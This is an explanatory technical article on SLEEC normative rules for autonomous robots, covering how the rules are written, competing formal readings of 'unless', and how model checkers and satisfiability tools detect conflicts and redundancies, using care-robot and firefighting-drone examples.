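# Detecting conflicts and redundancies among social, legal and ethical rules for autonomous systems

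## What these rules are and where they come from

SLEEC rules state what social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms require of a robot or other autonomous system, and when exceptions apply. Lawyers, ethicists, care workers and engineers write them together while the system is being designed, in a restricted form of English that a computer can also read. Each rule is short and usually looks sensible, but problems tend to appear when several rules apply at once. Researchers have built software to find those problems before the system is deployed.

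A home-care robot called ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) shows what can happen. It is a mobile robot with an arm, and it helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook a simple pasta dish. It can also call for help after a fall or a fire. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, list three of its rules, two of which concern emergency calls. In plain English:

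- When the smoke detector sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case do not call emergency support for 4 minutes.

The smoke rule protects the user from fire, and the exception in the fall rule is for a user who has fallen but does not want strangers in the house. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off one minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute 3, but the fall rule forbids any call up to minute 4, so the robot must break one of them.

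The rules conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If the fall happens at minute 0 and the alarm sounds at minute *s*, the ban runs from minute 0 to minute 4, and the robot must place the call between *s* and *s* + 2. It cannot follow both rules if that whole window lies inside the ban, which happens when *s* + 2 ≤ 4, or *s* ≤ 2. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines time limits in the rule language to include their end point, so an alarm at exactly two minutes still causes a conflict, because minute 4 is both the last moment to call in time and the last moment of the ban. If the alarm sounds at two and a half minutes, the robot can wait for the ban to end and call in the remaining half minute.

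(In their prose, Calinescu and colleagues put the dangerous interval at three minutes, and they also give the ban's length as three minutes. The rule in their table has a four-minute ban, and two minutes is what follows from it. A three-minute ban would make the interval one minute.)

The order of events also matters. If the alarm comes first, the robot can avoid the conflict by calling at once. But the smoke rule allows it to wait for up to two minutes, and if the user falls and refuses help during that wait, the rules conflict again. The same conflict had already appeared in an earlier ALMI rule set, which *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) used as an example. The smoke rule in that set allowed 300 seconds for the call. Shortening the ban is one possible repair.

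### From a principle to a rule

In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) introduced SLEEC rules and a method for writing them. They explain the five letters using the norm of dignity in adult care. Socially, dignity may mean that the robot addresses users by their preferred title, such as Dr or Rabbi. Legally, it means keeping personal information confidential unless the user permits disclosure. Ethically, it means letting people do what they want to do for themselves, such as making their own tea. Empathetically, it might mean leaving doors open so that the user can get around more easily. Culturally, it might mean helping with religious vestments as part of the daily routine.

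These categories overlap a good deal, and Townsend and colleagues do not try to draw sharp lines between them. They want the list to be broad enough that nobody forgets a whole kind of concern. A rule's category can still matter in practice. Infringing a social norm of privacy may cause embarrassment, while infringing a legal one may lead to a civil action. Empathy is a slightly odd member of the list because the York team regards it as something the system's designers need, and does not expect to build it into a machine.

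A principle like dignity or privacy is too general for an engineer to program. The method therefore moves in steps from principle to proxy to capability to rule, and then to the rule's exceptions. The running example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home and monitors their well-being while doing so.

Townsend and colleagues start their list of principles with the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties, which include keeping faith, justice and non-maleficence (not doing harm). They add principles from human-rights law, professional codes, AI guidelines and cultural and religious sources. They deliberately leave the list unranked because they think a principle's weight depends on where the robot works and what it is doing.

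The next step is the proxy, something concrete enough to act on or check that stands in for the principle. Assent stands in for autonomy. Privacy has two proxies, a visual one (nobody should see the user half-dressed) and an informational one (personal data should be handled soundly). A proxy never captures the whole principle. As Townsend and colleagues acknowledge, a set of privacy rules captures only some features of privacy.

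The proxy then has to connect to a capability, something the robot's hardware and software can do. The rule writers learn about these capabilities from roboticists. The dressing robot has cameras, voice recognition and a touch screen, it can open and close the curtains, and the user wears a smart watch that detects falls. A rule about facial expressions is useless for a robot that cannot recognise them. Sometimes a rule that everybody wants shows that the robot needs a new capability. Capabilities also raise concerns of their own. An infrared motion sensor has few implications for privacy, but one that uses a camera has more.

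When a capability relates to a proxy, the stakeholders write a preliminary rule. They identify the concerns it raises, decide which principle should prevail if two conflict, and add that decision to the rule as an exception. They then check the amended rule again because it may raise new concerns. ALMI's fall rule came about in much this way, from the principle of autonomy, the proxy of assent, and the capability to check by voice whether the user assents to a call.

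### The curtain rule

The example that recurs throughout this literature concerns the dressing robot and the curtains. It went through three versions:

1. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them.
2. The same, unless the user is undressed, in which case the robot leaves the curtains closed and tells the user why.
3. The same again, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens the curtains after all.

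The first version follows from respect for autonomy, since the user gave an instruction. But the robot dresses people, so the user may well be wearing little at the time, and the stakeholders flag privacy as a concern. The second version addresses that concern. Townsend and colleagues score the effect of each exception on the principles involved, and they rate this one as good for privacy and explainability (the robot gives its reason) and bad for autonomy and psychological health.

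The last of those drawbacks leads to the third version. A user whose robot refuses to open the curtains may become very upset, and the stakeholders rate that harm as severe. So they add a second exception, which restores autonomy and protects the user's state of mind but reduces privacy. This choice is a judgement the stakeholders negotiated, not a logical necessity, and a different group might have put privacy first even when the user was very upset.

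The rule can go beyond three versions. Townsend and colleagues mention a possible further exception for night-time with the lights off, when open curtains would expose nobody. They accept that the list of exceptions can always grow, and suggest stopping when more work on a rule no longer adds to anyone's confidence in it. The stacked exceptions read naturally enough in English, but the exact meaning of "unless" needs some care.

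### Events, measures and traces

For a computer to check the rules, they need a more regular form: "when trigger then response unless exception". ALMI's third rule, about meals, looks like this:

`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, distinguish events from measures in these rules. Events, such as MealTime, InformUser and RemindLater, happen at an instant, and their names start with a capital letter. An event can come from the robot, a person making a request, or another component, such as the timer that announces the meal. A measure is a value that the robot can read whenever it needs to, and its name starts with a small letter. The measure userOccupied is either true or false. Other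 measures are numbers, such as room temperature, or points on a scale, such as light, moderate and strong wind.

Some measures are simple sensor readings, while others are guesses from indirect evidence. For example, the robot may have to infer a user's distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. The final exception in the curtain rule depends on an inferred value of this kind. Checking the rules, though, assumes that every measure always has a value.

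The trigger is the event that brings a rule into force, here MealTime. It may carry a condition on measures, so that the rule applies only if a person is nearby, for example. The response is what the rule requires, usually within a time limit. It can also be a prohibition, as in the fall rule, and a prohibition needs a time limit too, because otherwise a single trigger would forbid the event permanently. Each "unless" clause is a defeater, which cancels or replaces the original response if its condition holds. A fallback, introduced by "otherwise", applies when the response does not happen in time. A firefighting drone that has to sound an alarm within two seconds of starting its camera near a person might have to fly home if it fails to do so, for instance because its loudspeaker is broken.

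A defeater and a fallback are easy to confuse. The meal rule's defeater depends on a fact about the situation, namely whether the user is busy. The drone's fallback applies only after a deadline has passed without the alarm.

The remaining term is trace. A trace is a timed record of one possible course of events. In the version that Feng and colleagues use, it is a finite list of moments in order, and each entry gives the time, the events that happen then and the value of every measure. The bad afternoon at the start of this section makes a short one:

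| Time | Event | Does the user assent? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | HumanOnFloor | no |
| 1 min | SmokeDetectorAlarm | no |
| 3 min | CallEmergencySupport | no |

This trace breaks the fall rule. Without its last line, it would break the smoke rule instead. Moving the call does not help, because the ban covers every moment early enough to satisfy the smoke rule. A trace obeys a rule set if it breaks none of the rules, and the behaviour that a rule set allows is the collection of all traces that obey it. The checking tools analyse that collection, usually without listing each trace.

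### How a rule set goes wrong

Townsend and colleagues assess the preliminary rules one at a time and stop after the last one. This is a good way to find tension within a rule, like the one between autonomy and privacy over the curtains. Their process has no separate step for comparing the finished rules with each other. ALMI's problem arises between rules, and someone reading the fall rule on its own would have little reason to think about smoke.

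Such accidents are more likely when many people write the rules. Feng and colleagues note that ethicists, lawyers, regulators and users have different objectives and responsibilities, some of which are always incompatible and some only in special circumstances. For example, a rule that protects patients' privacy while they dress works well unless a patient is claustrophobic and insists on open curtains. Different authors may also ask for the same thing in different words, as when one rule requires respect for privacy on social grounds and another requires compliance with data-protection law. When Getir Yaman and colleagues tried out their language, they recruited five experts from fields such as law, ethics, psychology and engineering, who wrote rules independently before meeting to negotiate.

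Even one careful author can draw on several norms and write rules that contradict or repeat each other. Exceptions multiply the cases a reader has to keep in mind, and because rules have time limits, two rules can conflict even when their triggers happen minutes apart. The arithmetic for ALMI was simple because there were only two rules and one exception, but fifty rules would be harder to check by eye.

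The literature distinguishes four main faults:

- A **conflict** exists when events can reach a point from which the system cannot obey all of its rules.
- A rule is **redundant** if removing it would not enlarge the behaviour that the rule set allows.
- A rule set is **insufficient** if the system can obey every rule in it and a listed undesirable behaviour can still occur.
- A rule set is **over-restrictive** if obeying it makes a listed purpose of the system impossible to achieve.

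The first two faults concern the rules alone. Finding the other two requires someone to list what the system must never do and what it is meant to do, so the check can only be as good as those lists.

### Who built the tools

Much of this work comes from three groups. A group at the University of York presented SLEECVAL, the first of the checking tools, in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023). The larger toolkit SLEEC-TK followed in *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024). Both tools compare rules in pairs, using a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a finite model. The second group, in Toronto and now also Montréal, built LEGOS-SLEEC, which Feng and colleagues introduced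 in 2024 with co-authors from York and Kolyakov and colleagues improved in 2025. It checks the rule set as a whole with a satisfiability checker, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. The third group is at the Gran Sasso Science Institute in L'Aquila. Its paper *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) moves the curtain rule to a nursing home and translates it into classical logic. With partners in Karlsruhe and Bergamo, the group also built SLEEC@run.time, which enforces rules while a robot is running and is described in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026). The groups have begun to combine their work. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous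 Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Brasília, Montréal, Toronto and L'Aquila, extends LEGOS-SLEEC so that it can derive rules from a model of what the stakeholders want.

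## The rule language and the meaning of "unless"

The York group designed the SLEEC language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. An if-then-else notation could have expressed the same rules, but Getir Yaman and colleagues report that these stakeholders strongly preferred "when … then … unless" because it keeps rules with several exceptions readable. But "unless" is an ordinary English word, and people do not always agree on what it means. Two published translations of it into logic give different answers for the same rule.

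### What the author declares

A specification in this language has two blocks. The definitions block lists everything the rules may mention, and the rules block contains the rules themselves. Getir Yaman and colleagues use the example of a firefighting drone. It looks for fires at a warehouse with a thermal camera, reports their position to a human operator and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. Its definitions block has eight entries:

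| Kind | Name | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| event | `BatteryCritical` | the battery is very low |
| event | `CameraStart` | the operator turns on the camera |
| event | `SoundAlarm` | the drone sounds its loudspeaker |
| event | `GoHome` | the drone flies back to base |
| measure | `personNearby` (boolean: true or false) | whether the vision software has detected a person |
| measure | `temperature` (numeric) | the air temperature |
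| measure | `windSpeed` (scale) | light, moderate or strong |
| constant | `ALARM_DEADLINE` | the time allowed for the alarm |

The author lists the points of a scale from lowest to highest, so that a rule can test whether the wind is stronger than "light". A constant is a fixed value that the author may leave open until deployment, since it can depend on the hardware or the user's preferences. The model checker needs a value, so Getir Yaman and colleagues set this constant to 3 for their analysis.

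The names are only labels. Nothing in the file connects `GoHome` with flying. If two authors choose different names for the same action, the tools treat it as two actions.

### What the author can write

The drone's sample rules use every construct in the language:

| Rule | Text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Rule1 | `when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm` | warn people that the drone is filming |
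| Rule2 | Rule1 with `within 2 seconds` added | warn them before the filming has gone on for long |
| Rule2_a | Rule2 with `otherwise GoHome` added | leave if the warning fails |
| Rule3 | `when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes` | keep a blaring drone away from the operators at its base |
| Rule4 | `when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35` | avoid sounding an alarm beside a person, except near a fire |

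A trigger's condition on measures can combine comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", but it cannot bring a rule into force without an event. If the temperature rises above 35 degrees and no event happens, no rule comes into force. A rule author who wants a rule to respond to the heat has to declare an event for it. One of the experts who tried out the language declared such an event, `FireConfirmed`.

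Time limits can be in seconds, minutes, hours or days. The alarm in Rule2_a might fail because the loudspeaker is broken or because another rule forbids a loud noise so close to a person, and the fallback covers both cases. A fallback can therefore resolve some conflicts between rules.

Rule4 has two defeaters. If a person, probably a firefighter, is nearby, the drone flies home and does not sound its alarm. If the temperature is above 35 degrees, there is probably a fire. Getir Yaman and colleagues consider the fire more important than the concern about filming a bystander. The second defeater has no new response, so the drone may keep filming. Rule writers can use curly brackets to show which response a defeater belongs to.

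### When a trace obeys a rule

Checking rules like these requires an exact test of whether a trace obeys them. Feng and colleagues first rewrite each rule without "unless". For example, "when the user requests open curtains, open them within 30 minutes unless the user is underdressed" becomes "when the user requests open curtains and is not underdressed, open them within 30 minutes". If a defeater has its own response, they add a rule for that case.

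They then define when each part of a rule is fulfilled. Let δᵢ be the clock time of the trace's *i*-th entry, and suppose the trigger occurs at entry *i*.

- **Obligation** ("*e* within *t*"): the trace fulfils it if *e* happens at some entry *j* whose time δⱼ lies between δᵢ and δᵢ + *t*, end points included. The trace violates it at δᵢ + *t* if *e* has not happened by then.
- **Prohibition** ("not *e* within *t*"): the trace fulfils it if *e* happens at no entry in that interval. The first occurrence of *e* in the interval violates it.
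- **Conditional obligation** ("if *p*, then the obligation or prohibition"): the trace fulfils it if *p* is false at entry *i*, or if the trace fulfils what follows.
- **Fallback chain** ("this, otherwise that"): the trace fulfils it by fulfilling the first obligation. If it violates that obligation at some entry *j*, it can still fulfil the chain by fulfilling the rest, counted from *j*.
- **Rule**: the trace fulfils it if, at every entry where the trigger event happens and its condition holds, the trace fulfils the response.

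Under Rule2_a, suppose the operator starts the camera at second 10 with a person nearby. An alarm at second 11 fulfils the rule. If there is no alarm by second 12, the fallback begins at second 12. If the fallback had a limit of one minute, the drone would have until second 72 to fly home, because the minute is counted from second 12 rather than second 10. If the drone flies home in time, it has obeyed the rule even though it never sounded the alarm.

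A trace also fulfils a rule whose trigger never occurs. This matters for the later checks, because contradictory rules can look consistent if their triggers never occur. But a trace that ends just after the user's request does not fulfil the curtain rule, because the curtains never open in it. Feng and colleagues have a more lenient test for unfinished traces, which counts only the breaches that have already happened.

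Under these definitions, the robot also reads the measures in a defeater only once, at the moment of the trigger. In Calinescu and colleagues' fall rule for ALMI, when the robot finds the user on the floor, it checks whether the user assents to an emergency call. If the user refuses but changes their mind two minutes later, the four-minute ban on calling still applies. The rule's author might not have intended this, and would need to add another event and another rule to specify different behaviour.

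Defeaters inside a fallback work differently, because the robot evaluates them when the fallback begins. One of the dressing robot's rules is `when DressingAbandoned then {RetryAgreed within 2 minutes otherwise {SupportCalled unless not assentToSupportCalls}}`. Here the robot checks the user's assent when the two minutes run out.

The York and Toronto conventions differ on a response with no time limit. Getir Yaman and colleagues (York) allow any amount of time to pass before the response. Feng and colleagues (Toronto) omit the limit when it is zero, so "then SoundAlarm" in their simplified form means that the alarm must sound immediately. Rule1 is therefore weaker than Rule2 and adds nothing to it under the York convention, but it is stricter than Rule2 under the Toronto convention. Writing out every time limit avoids this ambiguity when moving rules between the tools.

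### What "unless" means

Troquard and colleagues approach "unless" as a question about English. They first consider reading it as an exclusive "or", so that "*p* unless *q*" means that exactly one of *p* and *q* is true. "Ana is in Florence unless she is in Rome" seems to fit this reading, because she is in Florence if she is not in Rome, and she is not in Florence if she is in Rome. But the second inference holds only because nobody can be in two cities at once.

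Their next example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome," removes that background knowledge. If Ana is not in Rome, she attends. A listener may well assume that she stays away if she is in Rome, but the speaker can add "but if she is in Rome she may still attend remotely" without contradicting the original sentence.

This is a standard test in the philosophy of language, due to Paul Grice. If a speaker can cancel a suggestion without contradiction, the suggestion is not part of the sentence's meaning. Grice called such suggestions conversational implicatures. In the curtain rule, "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" suggests that the curtains stay closed when the user is undressed, but under the last clause the robot opens them if the undressed user is highly distressed. If the exclusive reading were right, the last clause would contradict the one before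 it.

Troquard and colleagues therefore adopt a weaker reading from the logician W. V. O. Quine:

*p* unless *q* = if not *q*, then *p*

On this reading, the sentence implies nothing about what happens when *q* is true. In classical logic it is equivalent to "*p* or *q*", with an inclusive "or", so swapping the two halves does not change its meaning. For example, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" is equivalent to "the user is undressed unless the robot opens the curtains". Troquard and colleagues admit that this is surprising, but they do not think it is a problem in SLEEC rules, which use a longer construction.

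The inclusive "or" is also the standard translation of "unless" in logic courses. Cook (2020) argues that whether this translation is correct depends on the logic used, and that an intuitionist should translate "unless" very differently. Intuitionists accept "*p* or *q*" only when they can establish one of the two, which makes it a stronger claim than "if not *q*, then *p*". Troquard and colleagues use classical logic, where the two claims are equivalent.

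The longer construction is "*p* unless *q*, in which case *r*". It has two parts:

(if not *q*, then *p*) and (if *q*, then *r*)

This specifies what happens when the exception holds, which Quine's reading leaves open. It also removes the odd symmetry, since exchanging *p* and *q* now changes the meaning.

### Translating a whole rule

A complete rule may have any number of exceptions. Troquard and colleagues write its general form as "if C₀ then O₀, unless C₁ in which case O₁, unless C₂ in which case O₂", and so on up to Cₙ and Oₙ. Each C is a condition and each O is what the robot must do. They bracket the rule so that each exception sits inside the one before it:

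if C₀ then (O₀ unless C₁ in which case (O₁ unless C₂ in which case (O₂ …)))

Applying the definition of "unless, in which case" at each level and then flattening the brackets gives a list of ordinary if-then statements, all of which must be true:

- if C₀ and not C₁, then O₀
- if C₀ and C₁ and not C₂, then O₁
- if C₀ and C₁ and C₂ and not C₃, then O₂
- and so on, until
- if C₀ and C₁ and … and Cₙ, then Oₙ

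They call this translation the compilation of the rule. To apply it to the curtain rule, they first remove an ambiguity. The English version uses "tells" twice, once for the user's request and once for the robot's explanation, so they replace it with "asks" and "says". They then give each piece of information a letter:

- *a*: the user asks the robot to open the curtains
- *d*: the user is dressed
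- *h*: the user is highly distressed
- *o*: the robot has an obligation to open the curtains
- *n*: the robot has an obligation not to open them
- *s*: the robot has an obligation to say why

So C₀ is *a*, C₁ is "not *d*" and C₂ is *h*. The responses are *o*, then *n* and *s* together, then *o* again. The compiled rule has three lines:

- if *a* and *d*, then *o*
- if *a* and not *d* and not *h*, then *n* and *s*
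- if *a* and not *d* and *h*, then *o*

The robot can use this translation directly, because its sensors supply the values of *a*, *d* and *h* and a standard logic program works out which obligations follow. If the user asks and is dressed, the robot must open the curtains however distressed the user is. If the user asks, is undressed and is fairly calm, the robot must leave them closed and explain. Troquard and colleagues also confirm that no unwanted obligations follow in their example cases. The translation has no deadlines, though. It establishes that the robot ought to open the curtains, but a separate planner has to make sure that it does.

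They also wrote the rule in Prolog and Answer Set Programming, two logic programming languages. In both, the robot treats the user as undressed whenever the fact "the user is dressed" is missing. If the clothing sensor failed, the robot would therefore keep the curtains closed for a calm user. That seems a sensible default here, but it depends on the rule's author choosing "dressed" rather than "undressed" as the basic fact.

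The obligations *o* (to open the curtains) and *n* (not to open them) are separate variables because "not *o*" would mean only that the robot has no obligation to open the curtains, which leaves it free to do so. But nothing in the compiled rule links the two variables. Suppose another author adds a rule that the robot must not open the curtains after dark. If a dressed user asks for open curtains at night, both *o* and *n* follow. The logic program finds no contradiction because it treats them as unrelated statements that can both be true, so the robot receives two obligations that it cannot carry out together.

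To expose the problem, someone has to add an axiom that *o* and *n* are never both true. Even then, the rules remain consistent, since they are all satisfied if nobody asks for anything. The contradiction appears only when we also add the facts that the user asks, the user is dressed, and it is dark.

### Two meanings for stacked exceptions

The SLEEC language handles a series of exceptions (defeaters) differently. Getir Yaman and colleagues define its meaning in a process algebra, a notation for describing how systems interact over time. In their definition, all the measures are read first, and then the defeaters are tested from last to first. The last defeater that is true decides the response, even if the earlier ones are false. Feng and colleagues group a series of defeaters as "((A unless B) unless C)", which gives the same result.

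In Troquard and colleagues' compilation, a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold. The drone's Rule4 shows the difference. Assume the operator has just started the camera:

| Person nearby? | Above 35 degrees? | SLEEC language | Troquard and colleagues' compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | SoundAlarm | SoundAlarm |
| yes | no | GoHome | GoHome |
| no | yes | no duty | SoundAlarm |
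| yes | yes | no duty | no duty |

The SLEEC language and the compilation differ in the third row, where it is hot and nobody is nearby. In the SLEEC language, the temperature defeater is true, so it cancels the alarm. In the compilation, the temperature defeater is an exception to the rule about people nearby, so it doesn't apply when nobody is nearby, and the drone has to sound the alarm.

Either reading is reasonable English. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the heat permits the drone to use its camera without restrictions, which fits their semantics. In the curtain rule, "unless the user is highly distressed" reads more naturally as an exception to the exception, which fits the compilation. Troquard and colleagues say in a footnote that a similar analysis would work for the other bracketing. When worked through, that analysis gives exactly the same answers as the SLEEC language,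 so the two semantics differ only in where the brackets go.

Unfortunately, the curtain rule, the favourite example in the literature, gives the same result under both readings. They could differ only for a user who is dressed and highly distressed. In the SLEEC language the last clause applies, and in the compilation the original response applies, but the robot opens the curtains either way. If the last clause also required the robot to give a warning first, such a user would hear it only under the SLEEC language's reading. De Sanctis and colleagues, writing in 2026, still describe each exception as pre-empting "the original response", which is compatible with both readings.

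For some rules, both readings agree because of how the conditions relate. One rule for the dressing robot allows two minutes to dress an underdressed user, 90 seconds if the room is below 19 degrees, and 60 seconds if it is below 17. Any room below 17 degrees is also below 19, so the last exception can never hold without the one before it, and both readings give the same time limit. The order of the exceptions still matters, because if the 17-degree exception came first, the 60-second limit would never apply under either reading.

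Another of the dressing robot's rules shows how easily an author can misuse `unless`: `when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes unless not assentToSupportCalls unless emergency`. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's assent to call for support, except in an emergency. Under their semantics, however, the robot has no duty to call anyone in an emergency, even if the user assents, because the last defeater is true and has no response attached. The compilation is slightly closer to the intended meaning, since it requires a call in an emergency if the user assents, but it still requires none if the user does not.

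Naming the response in the last clause, as in "unless emergency then SupportCalled within 1 minutes", gives the intended result under both readings. Without this fix, a robot that ignored emergencies would pass a check against the rule.

### The proposal to drop "unless"

Assadi and Inverardi (2026) argue in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* that "unless" should be dropped. They object that treating it as a logical connective leads to inconsistencies, because "*p* or *q* or *r*" is not equivalent to "(*p* or *q*) and (*p* or *r*)". Inverardi also co-authored the paper by Troquard and colleagues, so this argument partly reconsiders earlier work.

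The two formulas do differ. Let *p* be "the robot opens the curtains", *q* "the user is undressed" and *r* "the user is asleep". Under Quine's reading, a single rule with both exceptions becomes "*p* or *q* or *r*", so either exception excuses the robot. Two rules with one exception each become "(*p* or *q*) and (*p* or *r*)". If the user is undressed but awake, the rule about sleep still requires the robot to open the curtains. Splitting a rule's exceptions between two rules therefore changes what the robot must do, which is a useful warning for teams that write rules. But it is hard to see an inconsistency here, because the formulas express different rules and neither contains a contradiction. The objection also concerns "unless" on its own, whereas the compilation uses "unless, in which case".

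Their replacement is an explicit if-then-else. For the curtains, it reads: if the user is dressed, open them; else if the user is not highly distressed, do not open them; else open them. This gives the same answers as the compilation, except that it omits the spoken explanation.

Their general template is less successful. It translates "when c₀ then a₀ unless c₁ in which case a₁" into "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁". Because c₀ is the trigger in the original pattern, the template, taken literally, carries out the default response whenever the trigger occurs and never reaches an exception. The curtain version works only because Assadi and Inverardi moved the user's request outside the structure and reversed the conditions, testing for "dressed" and "not highly distressed".

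An if-then-else does force the author to choose an order for the tests, and that removes the ambiguity. It does not ensure that the author chooses the right order. The York semantics is itself an if-then-else that begins with the last exception, and it disagrees with the one that Assadi and Inverardi propose. The lawyers and ethicists who helped design the SLEEC language also found rules with "unless" easier to read. A tool could keep the word and show the author a table of cases like the one for Rule4, so that the author can see what the rule requires in each of them. (The rest of Assadi and Inverardi's paper concerns measures with degrees, such as how distressed a user is.)

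### What the authors could not write

The five experts who tried the SLEEC language found it intuitive on the whole, but Getir Yaman and colleagues report that it forced them to change some of their rules. The experts complained mainly that every prohibition must have a time limit. A designer might well want a permanent ban, for instance on sharing a recording after the user has withdrawn consent. The nearest substitute is a ban with a very long limit, which makes the model checker much slower.

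They also could not require two events in one response. The curtain rule needs this because the robot should both refuse and explain, but in the York version it only refuses. Some of the experts got around this by inventing combined events, such as `InformBystanderAndSprayWater`. Names are only labels, so this event has no connection with `SprayWater`. A rule that forbids spraying water would not formally conflict with one that requires the combined event, although the drone could not obey both. It is safer to write two rules with the same trigger and one response each, but the author then has to repeat the exceptions in both, and anyone who changes one rule has to remember the other. Troquard and colleagues' translation does not have this problem because a response can be any combination of obligations.

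The experts also had to replace vague times such as "in a few minutes" with exact ones. This is inconvenient for the person writing the rules, but the checks depend on it. Without exact times, nobody could have calculated when ALMI's two emergency rules conflict.

Another limit of the language is that its events have no parameter for the person or object involved. Troquard and colleagues describe a service desk where people take numbered tickets and may give up their turn to someone with a disability. Ana has ticket 3 and is willing to let blind people go first. Luc has ticket 5, is blind and would like to go earlier. The system should call Luc and thank Ana. In Prolog, this takes a few lines, with a rule that applies to any two people who meet the conditions. In the SLEEC language, the rule's author would need separate events for calling and thanking each person.

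## Conflicts between two rules and how a model checker finds them

The York tools check rules two at a time. They translate each rule into a small abstract machine, run the two machines side by side, and search for a point where they block each other. SLEEC-TK uses a revised version of SLEECVAL's translation, and Getir Yaman and colleagues published the full definitions in a 2025 journal article. The method is now part of a larger framework. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) presents that framework as a tutorial for researchers and engineers.

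### Processes and the tock

The abstract machines come from Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1978. A CSP process describes which events can happen next. For example, the process `GoHome → Skip` accepts the event `GoHome` and then finishes. A process can also offer a choice of events, or read a value and continue in one of several ways.

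When two processes run in parallel, they may share some events. A shared event can happen only when both processes accept it. If they share `GoHome` and `SoundAlarm`, but one process accepts only `GoHome` and the other accepts only `SoundAlarm`, then nothing can happen, which is called a deadlock.

Ordinary CSP describes the order of events but not the time between them. In the early 1990s Bill Roscoe developed a dialect called tock-CSP for reasoning about timed systems, as *Translating between models of concurrency* (2019) recounts. Tock-CSP adds an event called tock, which marks the passage of one unit of time. In the York tools, one tock is one second. All processes share this event, so time passes for all of them together.

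A two-second deadline is a process that accepts at most two tocks before the required event. If the event has not happened by then, the process refuses a third tock, which means that any further delay would break the rule.

FDR, a model checker for CSP, searches for deadlocks. It has special support for tock-CSP, described in *Priorities in tock-CSP* (Ribeiro, Baxter and Cavalcanti, 2019). One of its operators gives some events priority over others, so that time advances only after a process has finished its internal steps.

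Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP rather than a logic because it lets them check the rules against each other and check a model of the robot against the rules. In their view, first-order logic would have provided immediate support only for the first check, and temporal logic only for the second.

### From a rule to a process

Each rule becomes a trigger process followed by a monitoring process. When the monitoring process finishes, the rule starts again from the beginning. The drone's Rule2, `when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds`, works like this:

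1. The trigger process accepts `CameraStart` or `SoundAlarm`. An alarm at this stage changes nothing, because the rule imposes no restrictions until its trigger occurs.
2. After `CameraStart`, the process reads `personNearby` before any tock can happen. If nobody is nearby, it returns to step 1.
3. If somebody is nearby, the monitoring process begins. It accepts `SoundAlarm`, with at most two tocks before it.
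4. After the alarm, the rule returns to step 1.

The monitoring process depends on the kind of response:

| Response in the rule | What the monitoring process accepts |
|---|---|
| `SoundAlarm` | the alarm, after any number of tocks |
| `SoundAlarm within 2 seconds` | the alarm, after at most 2 tocks |
| `SoundAlarm within 2 seconds otherwise GoHome` | the alarm during the first 2 tocks, and after that only `GoHome` |
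| `not GoHome within 5 minutes` | 300 tocks and nothing else |

If the rule has defeaters, they decide which of its responses the process monitors.

The process in the last row of the table is stricter than the rule it translates. The rule forbids only `GoHome`, but during those 300 seconds the process also refuses all the rule's other events. This has odd consequences for pairs of rules.

### Running two rules together

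To check a pair, the tool runs both rules in parallel and makes them share every event that appears in both. Another process gives both rules the same values for the measures. Without it, one rule could be checked with the user dressed and the other with the user undressed, and the tool would report a conflict that could never happen.

If two rules have no events in common, they cannot block each other, so the tool skips them. The 21 rules that Getir Yaman and colleagues collected for the dressing robot form 210 pairs, but only 49 of those pairs needed checking. However, the tool may skip two conflicting rules if they use different names for the same action.

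For the remaining pairs, Getir Yaman and colleagues define freedom from conflict as follows. Two rules are conflict free if, after every course of events that both rules allow, there is some way to continue that includes an event other than a tock. A pair can fail this test in two ways:

- In a **deadlock**, nothing can happen, not even a tock.
- In a **timed deadlock**, time can pass, but no other event can ever happen again.

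While a five-minute ban is in force, its process accepts only tocks, but this pause is not a timed deadlock because other events become possible when the ban ends.

The definition covers only whether an event can happen, not whether the robot will perform it. *Temporal Reasoning Through Automatic Translation of tock-CSP into Timed Automata* (2021) points out that tock-CSP has no direct way to check that something eventually happens. The check is therefore fairly weak for a rule without a deadline.

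The simplest published conflict comes from the 2023 paper in which Getir Yaman and colleagues presented SLEECVAL. One rule requires the dressing robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request. The other forbids it to open them if the user is undressed. (This early version of the language allowed a ban without a time limit.) FDR found this trace:

`OpenCurtainsRequested → userUndressed.true → tock → tock → tock`

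After the third tock, the first rule prevents any more time from passing, and the second prevents the curtains from opening. Nothing else can happen, so the pair deadlocks.

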